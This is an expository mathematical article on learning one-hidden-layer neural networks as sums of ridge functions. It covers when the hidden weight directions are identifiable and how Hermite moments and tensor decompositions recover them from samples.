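# Learning shallow networks as sums of neurons and recovering their hidden directions

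## What is a sum of neurons, and what does recovering its directions mean?

A shallow network is a neural network with one hidden layer. It takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and returns a weighted sum of k simple units, its neurons:

f(x) = a_1 s(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_k s(w_k·x + b_k)

In this formula, w_i is the weight vector of neuron i, and w_i·x is its inner product with the input. The bias b_i shifts the inner product, the activation s turns the result into a response, and the output weight a_i scales that response. Much of the theory takes s to be the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron depends on the input only through one number, the projection of x onto the direction of w_i. Recovering these hidden directions means working them out from inputs and outputs alone. Whether this can be done is an old question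 in statistics that learning theorists are still studying. It has also begun to interest people who study the internals of trained networks, because a neuron's direction may indicate what it responds to.

Mathematicians call a function of this kind a ridge function. It has the form g(v·x), where v is a unit vector and the response function g is any function of one variable. Logan and Shepp (1975), in *Optimal reconstruction of a function from its projections*, studied how to reconstruct a cross-section of an object from X-ray measurements along n directions. They found that, among all the cross-sections that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest average square is a sum of n ridge functions, one for each direction. Unlike the directions in a trained network, these were known in advance, because whoever set up the X-ray beam had chosen them.

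Three ReLU neurons in the plane show most of the geometry. Let their directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart, and give each neuron output weight 1 and bias −1. Each neuron outputs zero until the input's projection onto its direction reaches 1, then rises with slope 1. Its graph over the plane is a flat half-plane and a ramp that meet along a crease perpendicular to the neuron's direction. The three creases divide the plane into seven regions. The middle region is a triangle around the origin where no neuron is active, so the sum f is 0. At (2, 0), across the first crease, f = 1. It is also 1 at (2, 1), because only the first neuron is active there and moving perpendicular to v₁ doesn't change the projection onto v₁.

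Beyond a corner of the triangle, two neurons are active at once. Past the corner between v₁ and v₂, the function climbs along v₁ + v₂, which equals −v₃. The function is a single tilted plane in that region, so someone looking only there might attribute it to one neuron with direction −v₃. We can tell the two neurons apart only by the creases at the region's edge. Many theorems leave out the biases, in which case every crease passes through the origin and the flat triangle disappears.

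### Predicting well without finding the directions

One goal is a small prediction error, meaning that the average of (h(x) − f(x))² is small for the function h that the learner returns. Another is direction recovery, meaning that the learner returns vectors close to the true v_i. When two neurons are nearly parallel, a learner can have a small prediction error without recovering their directions.

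Let u and v be unit vectors at an angle θ, let f(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x), and let h(x) = ReLU((u + v)·x) be a single neuron that replaces both. The two functions agree wherever u·x and v·x have the same sign, so they differ only in two thin wedges of the input space where one neuron of f is active and the other is not. If the coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, the average squared difference is (θ − sin θ)/π, or about θ³/19 for small angles. At 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), it is about 0.00005, while the average of f² is about 2. So h predicts f very accurately at small angles but does not recover its directions, because it has one vector instead of two, and that vector lies along neither u nor v.

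A cruder inequality covers any single ReLU neuron. Turning its direction from u to v changes the output by at most ‖u − v‖ in root mean square, as Zheng (2026) notes in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*. Small errors in direction therefore cause only small errors in prediction, which helps a learner that only has to predict. But it also means the data contain very little evidence for telling two close directions apart. Neurons with tiny output weights cause a similar problem, because a learner can miss them entirely and lose almost no accuracy.

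The learner's answer can also differ in form from the target. In *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) aim for accurate prediction and do not require the learner to return the same kind of network that produced the data. Their algorithm returns a linear function plus at most k absolute values |v·x|. This form does not reduce accuracy, because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2 and the linear halves of all the neurons add up to one linear function. But |v·x| is the same for v and −v, and one returned vector may represent several hidden ones that lie close together.

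That last allowance suggests a standard between the two goals, in which every neuron of appreciable weight must have some returned vector near it, but the vectors need not match the neurons one to one. Zheng also requires the converse, that every returned vector lie near a true direction, and measures distance up to sign, as the smaller of ‖u − v‖ and ‖u + v‖. In the example above, h would pass this test at a tolerance of three degrees but fail at one. A claim of recovery therefore means little without a tolerance and a statement of whether close directions count separately.

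With good estimates of the directions and a known activation, it is easy to learn to predict well. Only the output weights remain to fit, and with squared error this is a convex problem that standard methods solve. There is no similarly easy way to recover the directions from good predictions.

### What the learner may look at

With sample access, the learner receives random inputs and their outputs. With query access, it chooses the inputs itself and can use earlier outputs to decide what to try next. Customers who buy access to a model over the internet have something like query access. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) allows small errors in the outputs, each at most a fixed amount ε.

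The last kind of access is to the weights themselves. Someone who has the weights can compute the output for any input, so they also have query access. Someone with query access can produce samples by drawing random inputs from a chosen distribution and querying the output for each. A method that works with one kind of access therefore also works with any stronger kind.

Different lists of first-layer weights w_i can compute the same function, so reading the weights of a shallow network is not enough to recover the hidden directions. Trained networks also tend to have more neurons than they need. *Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for a shallow network trained by gradient descent on a target with M hidden directions. The guarantee requires the number of neurons to grow at least as fast as M^1.5, and after the first layer has trained, some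 of those neurons still point along none of the true directions. The rows of the first layer therefore mix the true directions with others, and the second stage of training has to pick out the useful neurons.

Most networks of interest are also deep. A deep network may contain a function, from one internal layer to a later quantity, that is close to a sum of ridge functions even though no layer has that form. Someone with the weights can evaluate this function on any input but still has to find the sum. For this reason, Liu argues that queries are the natural setting for interpretability, where researchers already probe trained models with carefully chosen inputs.

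### Gaussian inputs

Theorems about random samples need a distribution for the inputs, and most assume the standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. This choice is convenient because rotating the inputs does not change their distribution, so the projection v·x is standard normal for every unit vector v. For any two unit vectors u and v, the projections u·x and v·x are also jointly normal with correlation u·v. An average that involves two neurons without biases therefore depends on their directions only through the angle between them, which is why the error formula above contains θ and nothing else about u and v.

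The other property is Stein's lemma. For a smooth function f, the average of f(x)x equals the average gradient of f. The gradient of a ridge function g(v·x) is g′(v·x)v, a multiple of v at every input. So for a single neuron, the average of output times input, which a learner can estimate from samples, points along the hidden direction v unless the average of g′ is zero. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, give g(t) = t² as an example where the average of g′ is zero, so the average of output times input doesn't reveal v.

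The Gaussian assumption is convenient, but real data often don't fit it. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and the words of a text are discrete. Liu calls the assumption unrealistic, and Bruna and Hsu count it among the critical drawbacks of methods based on such averages. If the input distribution is not normal but its density is known, one can use it to build substitutes for the Gaussian formulas, but the density of natural data is unknown. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) offers a more hopeful conjecture. A projection adds up many coordinates, so by the central limit theorem it should be roughly normal even when the coordinates are not. This requires directions that spread over many coordinates, since a neuron that depends on a single coordinate involves no averaging.

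### Hermite polynomials and tensor powers

When the average of f(x)x carries no information about the directions, one can multiply the output by a higher-degree polynomial of the input before averaging. For Gaussian inputs, the right choice is the Hermite polynomials. If z is a standard normal variable, the average of He_m(z)He_n(z) is zero whenever the degrees m and n differ, so each degree detects a part of the response function that the others miss. For example, degree 2 detects the response t², which degree 1 misses.

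Their partners are the tensor powers of a direction. The outer product of two vectors is the table of all products of their entries, and Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, write v^{⊗m} for the outer product of m copies of v. These are the three degrees that matter most here:

| Degree | Hermite polynomial | Tensor power of v | Entries |
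|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He₁(t) = t | the vector v, with entries v_i | d |
| 2 | He₂(t) = t² − 1 | the matrix with entries v_i v_j | d² |
| 4 | He₄(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3 | the array with entries v_i v_j v_k v_l | d⁴ |

For v = (0.6, 0.8), the second tensor power is the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The fourth tensor power has 16 entries, ranging from 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 to 0.8⁴ = 0.4096. Even powers are the same for v and −v, so the sign of v can't be recovered from them.

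Hermite polynomials are also defined for a vector x, and their values are then arrays of the same shapes. The symbol δ_ij equals 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise.

- Degree 1: H₁(x) has entries x_i.
- Degree 2: H₂(x) has entries x_i x_j − δ_ij.
- Degree 4: H₄(x) has entries x_i x_j x_k x_l, minus the six terms like δ_ij x_k x_l, plus the three terms like δ_ij δ_kl.

Multiplying H_m(x) entry by entry with v^{⊗m} and summing the products gives He_m(v·x), the one-variable Hermite polynomial evaluated at the projection v·x. (Some authors, including Bruna and Hsu, divide by the square root of m! so that every polynomial has average square 1.) The average of f(x)H_m(x) is the Hermite moment of degree m. For a shallow network without biases, this moment is a weighted sum of the tensor powers v_i^{⊗m}.

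### Index models, and an older method

Statisticians have long studied multi-index models, which are functions of many variables that depend on only a few combinations of them. Such a model has the form f(x) = g(Lx), where L is a matrix with r rows, usually far fewer than d, and g can combine the r projections in any way. When r = 1, it is called a single-index model or ridge function. A shallow network with few neurons is a multi-index model in which g is a sum with one term per projection. Physicists call these separable models committee machines, according to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026).

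Because g is arbitrary, a multi-index model does not determine individual directions. One can rotate the rows of L and undo the rotation inside g, so a learner can recover at most the subspace that the rows span. In a sum of neurons, no term mixes two projections, and this restriction may make the separate directions recoverable. It also leaves something to recover when there are many neurons. Once k reaches d, the directions usually span the whole space, so finding the subspace gives no information. Oko and colleagues point out that results for multi-index models with a fixed number of directions cover only networks much narrower than the input dimension. Liu treats the sum of many ridge functions as a different problem for much the same reason.

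Fitting such sums to data predates most of this theory. *Projection Pursuit Regression* (Friedman and Stuetzle, 1980; journal version 1981) introduced a regression method designed for many predictors. Methods that average over neighbouring data points work poorly in that setting, because in ten dimensions a cube that holds a tenth of uniformly spread data must span about 80 percent of the range of every coordinate. Projection pursuit instead projects the data onto candidate directions, fits a smooth curve to the responses along each one, and keeps the direction whose curve explains the most variance. It then subtracts that curve and repeats the search on what remains, until a new direction adds too little. The method estimates both the directions and the response functions from the data, and an analyst can inspect each curve. On air pollution records from San Jose, the first direction was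 essentially temperature minus wind speed. Friedman and Stuetzle acknowledged that the search may stop at a local optimum and that the method struggles with functions that vary equally strongly in all directions.

Their simplest test was the product x₁x₂ plus some noise. The product equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, a sum of two ridge functions along the diagonals. From 200 observations, the procedure returned the directions (0.71, 0.70) and (0.72, −0.69), almost exactly those diagonals. But x₁x₂ also equals (2x₁ + x₂)²/8 − (2x₁ − x₂)²/8, a sum of two ridge functions along different directions, so we could not tell from any amount of data which pair is the true one.

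## When does the function determine its directions?

The product x₁x₂ does not determine its directions, because squares along different directions can add up to the same function. The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², is a simpler example. Rotating the axes does not change distances, so (u·x)² + (v·x)² equals x₁² + x₂² for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors u and v in the plane. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (−0.8, 0.6), the cross terms 0.96x₁x₂ and −0.96x₁x₂ cancel, leaving x₁² + x₂².

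The hidden directions are identifiable if the function determines them up to order and other stated symmetries. More data and faster computers can't recover directions that aren't identifiable, and even identifiable ones may take a very large amount of computation to find.

### Changes that leave the output alone

Some changes to a neuron a·s(w·x + b) never affect the network's output, and any claim of identifiability has to allow for them.

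| Activation | Change to the neuron | Effect on its direction v |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Swap it with another neuron | None |
| ReLU | Multiply w and b by c > 0 and divide a by c | None |
| Odd, such as tanh | Reverse the signs of w, b and a | v becomes −v |
| Even, such as the square | Reverse the signs of w and b | v becomes −v |

These matter little, since they change at most the order and sign of the directions. Degenerate neurons are a bigger problem, and *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) begins by removing them. A neuron with output weight zero can have any direction without changing the function, and a neuron with w = 0 is constant and has no direction. If one neuron's w and b are a positive multiple of another's, the two act as a single neuron, and if their weighted outputs cancel, the direction disappears from the function. The theorems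 below therefore apply to minimal, or irreducible, networks, which have no such neurons.

### When a sum of ridge functions vanishes

Suppose two sums of ridge functions compute the same f. Subtracting one from the other gives a sum of ridge functions that is zero at every input, so every ambiguity in f corresponds to a way for such a sum to vanish. Only polynomials can do this. Let v₁, …, v_k be two or more directions, no two of them parallel (opposite vectors count as parallel), and let g₁, …, g_k be continuous functions of one variable. If

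g₁(v₁·x) + … + g_k(v_k·x) = 0 for every x,

then every g_i is a polynomial of degree at most k − 2.

The proof removes the terms one at a time by taking differences. Moving the input by a vector u changes g(v·x) into g(v·x + v·u), so the difference is zero whenever u is perpendicular to v. To isolate g₁, we choose for each other direction v_j a vector u_j that is perpendicular to v_j but not to v₁. The vector v₁ minus its projection onto v_j works, because v₁ and v_j are not parallel. We then replace the whole sum F(x) by F(x + u₂) − F(x). The result is still zero everywhere, the term along v₂ is gone, and every other term is still a ridge function along its old direction. Repeating this with u₃, …, u_k removes everything except the term along v₁. This leaves a (k − 1)-fold difference of g₁, with steps c_j = v₁·u_j, that is zero at every point.

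None of these steps is zero, and we can give c_j any size by rescaling u_j. If g₁ is smooth, we can divide by the steps and let them shrink. The derivative of g₁ of order k − 1 is then zero everywhere, so g₁ is a polynomial of degree at most k − 2. If g₁ has kinks, we first replace it with a smoothly weighted average over a short window. The averaged function satisfies the same difference equations, so it is a polynomial of degree at most k − 2. As the window shrinks, these polynomials converge to g₁. Their degrees are bounded, so g₁ is also a polynomial of degree at most k − 2. The same argument works for every other term.

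With two directions, only constants can cancel. With three, linear terms can cancel too, because the directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier example add up to zero, so v₁·x + v₂·x + v₃·x = 0. With four, squares can cancel, as in x₁² + x₂² − (u·x)² − (v·x)² = 0. The bound on the degree cannot be lowered. In the plane, the polynomials whose terms all have degree k − 2 form a space of dimension k − 1, so the k functions (v_i·x)^(k−2) always satisfy a linear relation.

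Liu starts from the fact that the Fourier transform of a ridge function g(v·x) is zero except on the line through the origin along v. This gives another explanation of the theorem. Lines along non-parallel directions meet only at the origin, so terms with non-parallel directions can cancel only there. A function whose transform is concentrated at the origin is a polynomial.

### Responses of bounded slope

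ReLU and tanh neurons have response functions of bounded slope, and a polynomial of bounded slope has degree at most 1. If we subtract one representation of f with such responses from another and combine the terms that lie along the same line, the theorem therefore implies that every combined response is a linear function plus a constant. So both representations must use the same lines for all their bending responses, and on each line the two responses can differ only by a linear function plus a constant.

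The argument holds even when the number of neurons k exceeds the dimension d. A hundred ReLU neurons in the plane have identifiable directions, up to sign, as long as no two are parallel. Linear responses don't have identifiable directions, because they add up to a single term c·x, and c can be written as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways. Having more directions than dimensions is an obstacle to identifiability only when the responses are linear or otherwise polynomial. Liu takes this as a reason for optimism about superposition, which other researchers had thought would make features impossible to identify.

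### ReLU neurons that face the other way

In a ReLU network, the ambiguity in the linear parts has a concrete form. ReLU satisfies s(t) − s(−t) = t. Turning a neuron round, from s(w·x + b) to s(−w·x − b), therefore keeps its crease where it was and changes the output only by the linear function w·x + b. If several neurons turn round at once, these changes can cancel. When w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0,

s(w₁·x) + s(w₂·x) + s(w₃·x) = s(−w₁·x) + s(−w₂·x) + s(−w₃·x)

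for every x. With the 120-degree directions, the input (2, 0) has projections 2, −1 and −1, and both sides equal 2. The creases are the same, but the neurons respond to opposite inputs. On the left the neuron along v₁ is active only when the first coordinate is positive, and on the right its replacement is active only when that coordinate is negative.

With biases, reversing the signs of some neurons' input weights and biases can also add a constant, which an output bias can absorb. In Ramakrishnan's example, s(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + s(−x₁ − 1) + s(−x₂ − 1) − 6 equals s(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + s(x₁ + 1) + s(x₂ + 1) − 10 for every input. The creases are in general position, and the network meets the conditions of an earlier published lemma, which wrongly states that networks computing the same function can differ only in the order and scaling of their neurons.

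The general rule follows from a description of shallow ReLU networks that *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses as a building block. The creases and the jump in gradient across each one determine the function up to a linear function and a constant, and its values on one region determine the rest. If k neurons have k different creases, any other network of k neurons that computes the same function must have one neuron on each crease, with the same jump, and the only freedom left is which way each neuron faces. Reversing a set of neurons preserves the function, up to a constant, exactly when the vectors a_i w_i in that set add up to zero.

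Linearly independent weight vectors contain no such set. If k exceeds d, the vectors can't be independent, but the probability of an exact zero sum is still 0 when they are drawn from a continuous distribution. This agrees with a theorem that Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu published in 2020. As Gegenfurtner and colleagues report it, for all parameter choices outside a negligible set, the function determines everything except the order and scale of the neurons. Ramakrishnan proves that once the degenerate neurons are removed, every further symmetry comes from the identity s(t) − s(−t) = t.

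In all these cases, the function still determines each neuron's direction up to sign. That information can be lost only when neurons that share a crease cancel there. For example, s(v·x) − s(−v·x) equals v·x, which has no crease, so v can't be separated from the other linear terms.

Depth adds further redundancy. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a network with two hidden layers that computes the same function as a network with one. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct deep networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network isn't. In experiments in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023), the probability that a freshly initialised network has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling its neurons fell towards 0 with depth, but rose towards 1 with width and input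 dimension.

### Sussmann's theorem for tanh

Tanh networks leave less freedom in the choice of parameters. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of a minimal shallow tanh network determines its parameters, up to the order of the neurons and the sign changes in the table. Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag published uniqueness results for tanh networks soon afterwards. The conditions for uniqueness are mild. In the form used in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026), every neuron must have a nonzero weight vector and a nonzero output weight, and no two neurons may have the same weights and bias up to a common sign. Parallel directions are allowed, provided the lengths or the biases differ.

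Much of the proof follows from the vanishing-sum theorem. We subtract two networks that compute the same function, merge any neurons that are equal up to sign, and group the rest by line. By the theorem, the neurons on each line sum to a polynomial. Since tanh is bounded, this polynomial is bounded and therefore constant. We still have to show that neurons on a single line can't cancel.

On that line, write the neurons as tanh(wt + b), where w is now a number, and let t take complex values. Each neuron then has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at t = −b/w + iπ(m + ½)/w for every integer m. Neurons with different ratios b/w have their poles on different vertical lines. Among neurons with the same ratio, the one with the largest |w| has a pole closer to the real axis than any pole of the others. No other neuron can cancel that pole, so this neuron's output weight in the difference must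 be zero. Repeating the argument without that neuron shows that the remaining output weights are zero too. Every neuron in one network therefore equals a neuron in the other, up to sign. Grohs and Trödler extend this idea to deep networks by finding poles that belong to only one neuron in a layer.

### Squares, cubes and Kruskal's condition

The bounded-slope argument does not cover polynomial activations, for which the answer depends on the degree. A sum of squares depends on its directions only through the matrix a₁v₁^{⊗2} + … + a_k v_k^{⊗2}, which can be split into such terms in many ways. A sum of cubes depends on the three-way table a₁v₁^{⊗3} + … + a_k v_k^{⊗3}. Borsoi and colleagues point out that each slice of such a table is a matrix made from the same vectors with different weights. The vectors can be rotated without changing one slice, but the same rotation will usually change another.

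Kruskal's theorem makes this precise. Let κ be the largest number such that every set of κ directions is linearly independent. A sum of k cubes determines its terms, up to order and a rescaling within each term, if

3κ ≥ 2k + 2.

For two or more independent directions, κ equals k and the condition always holds. When there are more directions than dimensions, κ is at most d, and it equals d for directions in general position. The condition then allows k to reach (3d − 2)/2, which is 14 directions in ten dimensions. Newer results, summarised by Borsoi and colleagues, raise the limit to roughly d²/3 for general three-way tables, whose terms each combine three different vectors. Sums of cubes can't reach that limit because their tables are symmetric, so only d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 entries can vary freely, and each cube uses d parameters. Typical directions are no longer unique beyond (d + 1)(d + 2)/6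 cubes, or 22 in ten dimensions, because there are then more parameters than free entries.

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, apply conditions of this type to networks with activation t^r. For a shallow network with one output and no biases, they show that almost every choice of parameters is identifiable, up to order and rescaling, if k and d are at least 2 and

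r ≥ (2k − 1)/(min(k, d) − 1).

If k is at most d, cubes are enough. If there are twice as many neurons as dimensions and d is at least 4, fifth powers are enough. In the plane, the condition becomes r ≥ 2k − 1. The vanishing-sum theorem gives the same bound, because two sums of k powers involve at most 2k directions and only powers up to 2k − 2 can cancel. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Usevich and colleagues say that stronger results on tensors would improve it.

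Squared neurons never satisfy this condition when the network has one output. They can when it has several, because each output supplies another matrix made from the same directions. For example, a network with two outputs and two squared neurons in three dimensions satisfies the condition for almost all weights.

### Nearly parallel directions and finite precision

All of these theorems assume exact outputs. When directions lie close together, two networks can have entirely different directions and still be almost impossible to tell apart.

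Let v and n be perpendicular unit vectors, and let w_j = v + 0.01j·n for j = 0, 1, …, 9. These ten weight vectors span about five degrees. One network has tanh neurons with weight vectors w₀, w₂, w₄, w₆ and w₈ and output weights 1, 36, 126, 84 and 9. Another has tanh neurons with weight vectors w₁, w₃, w₅, w₇ and w₉ and output weights 9, 84, 126, 36 and 1. The output weights are the binomial coefficients of order nine, so the difference between the networks at an input x is a ninth-order finite difference of tanh with step 0.01(n·x). It equals 10⁻¹⁸ times (n·x)⁹ times the ninth derivative of tanh at some point, and that derivative is at most 7,936 in absolute value.

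The two networks satisfy Sussmann's conditions and share no directions. Yet for inputs of length at most 1, their outputs reach almost 200 and differ by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is about the size of double-precision rounding errors on outputs that large. They agree this closely because a smooth response over such a narrow fan is almost a polynomial in the position j, and ten neurons are enough to cancel a polynomial of degree eight.

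ReLU neurons withstand this better because of their creases. With the same weights, the two networks differ by as much as 0.35, though only inside the thin wedge that contains the ten creases. It is harder to tell which way ReLU neurons face when k is much larger than d. For k unit weight vectors, there are 2^k ways to choose which neurons face backwards. Each choice changes the output by a linear function c·x, and all the possible vectors c lie in a ball of radius k/2. With 200 neurons in ten dimensions, this ball is too small to keep all 2²⁰⁰ vectors apart, so at least two of them are less than 0.001 from each other. For random weights, the probability that any two are exactly equal is zero.

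According to Grohs and Trödler's paper on stable sampling, exact outputs at 2P + 1 input points are enough to determine the function of a tanh network with P parameters everywhere. Almost every choice of 2P + 1 points works, and the same points work for all networks of the same shape. Under the conditions above, the outputs also determine the parameters up to order and sign. For example, a network of five tanh neurons in the plane has 21 parameters, counting an output bias, so 43 exact outputs would distinguish the two networks with interleaved directions.

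According to the same paper, Xia and Xu proved in 2025 that no finite set of points works for all shallow ReLU networks. For example, let t = v·x. The sums s(t) + s(t − 2h) and s(t − h/2) + s(t − 3h/2) agree except in the slab where t lies between 0 and 2h. For any finite set of points, one can shift the slab and make it thin enough to miss them all, so the two sums agree at every point in the set.

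For outputs with errors, Grohs and Trödler prove a stability theorem. Fix a bounded region of inputs and a compact set of parameters that satisfy the conditions above. Compactness keeps the parameters bounded and a definite distance away from the degenerate cases, such as two neurons that coincide. Then any two networks u and u′ from the set satisfy

largest difference at the 2P + 1 points ≥ δ × largest difference anywhere in the region,

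for some positive number δ. If the measured outputs have errors up to ε and a fitted network from the set matches them to within η, its error across the region is at most (ε + η)/δ. The theorem gives no useful value for δ.

The inequality also concerns the function rather than the directions, so it can't distinguish the two five-neuron networks above, which are nearly equal everywhere. For networks with nearby parameters, the proof bounds the difference in parameters, but the constant depends on the matrix that describes how the sampled outputs change with each parameter. The constant grows as the smallest singular value of this matrix shrinks. When two neurons approach each other, that value approaches zero and the bound becomes useless. Liu avoids the same problem by assuming a minimum angle between directions.

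Even stable recovery of the function can be infeasible in practice when a network is deep. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, study outputs so coarse that values below a threshold round to zero. They compose tanh many times to build networks with a sharp bump inside a small cube and values below the threshold elsewhere, so a learner whose points all miss the cube cannot detect the bump. In their example, the networks have 15 inputs, depth 12, width 45 and weights of size at most 2, and the threshold is 10⁻⁶⁹. Any method that uses at most 10⁷¹ samples has a worst-case error of at least 0.49. Some pairs of networks differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ at every sampled point but by about 0.5 elsewhere, so a δ that covered such networks would have to be below about 10⁻⁶⁸. However, the bumps require several layers, and the result sets no such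 limit for shallow networks.

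## How do averages over random samples reveal the directions?

Identifiability means that the directions can be determined in principle, but it doesn't provide a method for finding them. When the inputs are Gaussian, a learner can estimate the Hermite moments from samples, and linear algebra can often recover the directions from those moments. Between 2015 and 2021, several groups used this idea to develop algorithms with guarantees. Later work has built on these algorithms and removed some of their assumptions.

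### The moment identity

Let p(x) be the standard Gaussian density, which is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2). Its derivative in the i-th coordinate is −x_i p(x). Integration by parts moves a derivative from one factor of a product to the other and changes the sign, which proves Stein's lemma. Differentiating the density m times gives (−1)^m H_m(x)p(x), where H_m is the Hermite array of degree m, so for a smooth function f, integrating by parts m times gives

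average of f(x)H_m(x) = average of all m-th derivatives of f.

For a single neuron s(v·x), where v is a unit vector, every derivative brings out one factor of v by the chain rule. The array of m-th derivatives is therefore v^{⊗m} times the m-th derivative of s at v·x. The projection v·x is standard normal whatever v is, so the average of that derivative is the same number c_m for every neuron. Adding up the neurons of a network without biases gives

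average of f(x)H_m(x) = c_m (a₁v₁^{⊗m} + … + a_k v_k^{⊗m}).

ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but c_m also equals the average of s(z)He_m(z) over a standard normal z, which can be computed without derivatives. The constants for ReLU are as follows.

| Degree m | c_m for ReLU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/√(2π), about 0.399 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1/√(2π), about −0.399 |

For ReLU networks without biases, the moments of every odd degree above 1 are zero because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The linear term contributes only to degree 1, and the absolute value, an even function, contributes only to even degrees. The degree-1 moment, a single vector, is therefore the only one that changes when a neuron's direction is reversed. For tanh, which is odd, only the odd-degree moments can be nonzero.

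A learner estimates the exact averages from n samples, with errors that shrink like 1/√n. Mean-zero noise in the outputs makes these errors larger but does not bias the estimates.

### What degree 2 leaves open

The degree-2 moment is the matrix c₂ Σ_i a_i v_i^{⊗2}. Multiplying it by any vector gives a linear combination of the hidden directions. If the directions are linearly independent and no output weight is zero, these combinations fill the span of the directions. The learner can then search in k dimensions instead of d.

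The matrix doesn't determine the individual directions. For example, two ReLU neurons with output weight 1 along the axes e₁ and e₂ of the plane have a second moment of 0.399 times the identity matrix. Any other perpendicular pair would give the same matrix, which is the same ambiguity as in x₁² + x₂².

The fourth moment resolves this ambiguity. Here it equals −0.399(e₁^{⊗4} + e₂^{⊗4}), an array with four indices. We can reduce it to a matrix by contracting it twice with a vector u, which means multiplying each entry by the entries of u at its last two indices and summing over those indices. This turns v^{⊗4} into (v·u)²v^{⊗2}. With u = (0.8, 0.6), the result is −0.399 times the diagonal matrix with entries 0.64 and 0.36. Because its eigenvalues differ, its only eigenvector directions are e₁ and e₂.

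If u lies halfway between the axes, both eigenvalues are equal and the result is again a multiple of the identity, which does not reveal the axes. Algorithms therefore choose u at random, which makes exactly equal eigenvalues almost impossible. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, however, small sampling errors can still rotate the eigenvectors a long way.

### Directions that are not perpendicular

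A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the contraction alone can't recover hidden directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose the hidden directions are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, and both output weights are 1. Without the constants c₂ and c₄, the second moment M has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Contracting the fourth moment twice with u = (1, 0) gives a matrix A with rows (1.1296, 0.1728) and (0.1728, 0.2304). The eigenvectors of A lie about 10 and 100 degrees from the first axis, so neither is a hidden direction.

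Multiplying A by the inverse of M corrects this. The product AM⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.48) and (0, 0.36), and its eigenvectors are exactly (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Let V be the matrix with columns v_i, D the diagonal matrix of output weights and E the diagonal matrix with entries (v_i·u)². Then M = VDVᵀ and A = VDEVᵀ, so AM⁻¹ = VEV⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the columns of V. The output weights cancel, so their signs do not matter. Jennrich's algorithm, a standard method for decomposing tensors, applies the same idea to two contractions of a single array.

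Another way is to whiten the moments, which means changing coordinates so that M becomes the identity. This is possible if the output weights are all positive. The hidden directions are perpendicular in the new coordinates, so a decomposition method for perpendicular directions can find them. Reversing the change of coordinates then gives the original directions.

One such method, tensor power iteration, contracts a three-way array twice with a vector, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. If the terms of the array have equal weights and perpendicular directions, each step squares the vector's components along those directions, up to the rescaling. If the vector starts at (0.8, 0.6), the ratio of its smaller component to its larger one falls from 0.75 to 0.56, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.01, so the vector soon points along e₁. Other starting points lead to e₂.

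### From moments to a trained network

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, used whitening and power iteration to train a shallow network. The outputs are 0 or 1, and the network computes the probability of a 1. The algorithm decomposes a degree-3 moment to find the directions, estimates the biases with a Fourier method, and fits the output weights by regression. It is guaranteed to reach any desired prediction error ε, but it requires linearly independent weight vectors, a known input density and a sigmoid-like activation whose third derivative does not average to zero. For Gaussian inputs, the main term in the required number of samples grows like kd³/ε², multiplied by a factor that depends on how close the weight vectors are to being linearly dependent. The method does not cover ReLU without biases, because c₃ = 0.

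Both d³ and 1/ε² are expensive. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, reduced them to d and log(1/ε) with a procedure that has since become a common template:

1. Estimate the second moment from one batch of samples and compute the k-dimensional span of the directions. (If this moment is zero, as for tanh, contract a higher moment to a matrix instead.)
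2. Project a second batch onto that span and estimate a three-way array there, with k³ entries instead of d³. For ReLU, this array is the fourth moment contracted once with a random vector.
3. Decompose the small array and map the answers back to d dimensions.
4. Use a third batch to find the lengths and signs of the weight vectors and the signs of the output weights.
5. Run gradient descent on the squared error, starting from these estimates.

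The last step, gradient descent, changes how the number of samples depends on ε. With averages alone, one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many samples. Close to the true weights, however, the squared error curves upwards in every direction, so each gradient step reduces the distance to them by at least a fixed factor. Each further digit then takes the same number of steps and fresh samples as the one before. The decomposition only has to bring the estimate into this region.

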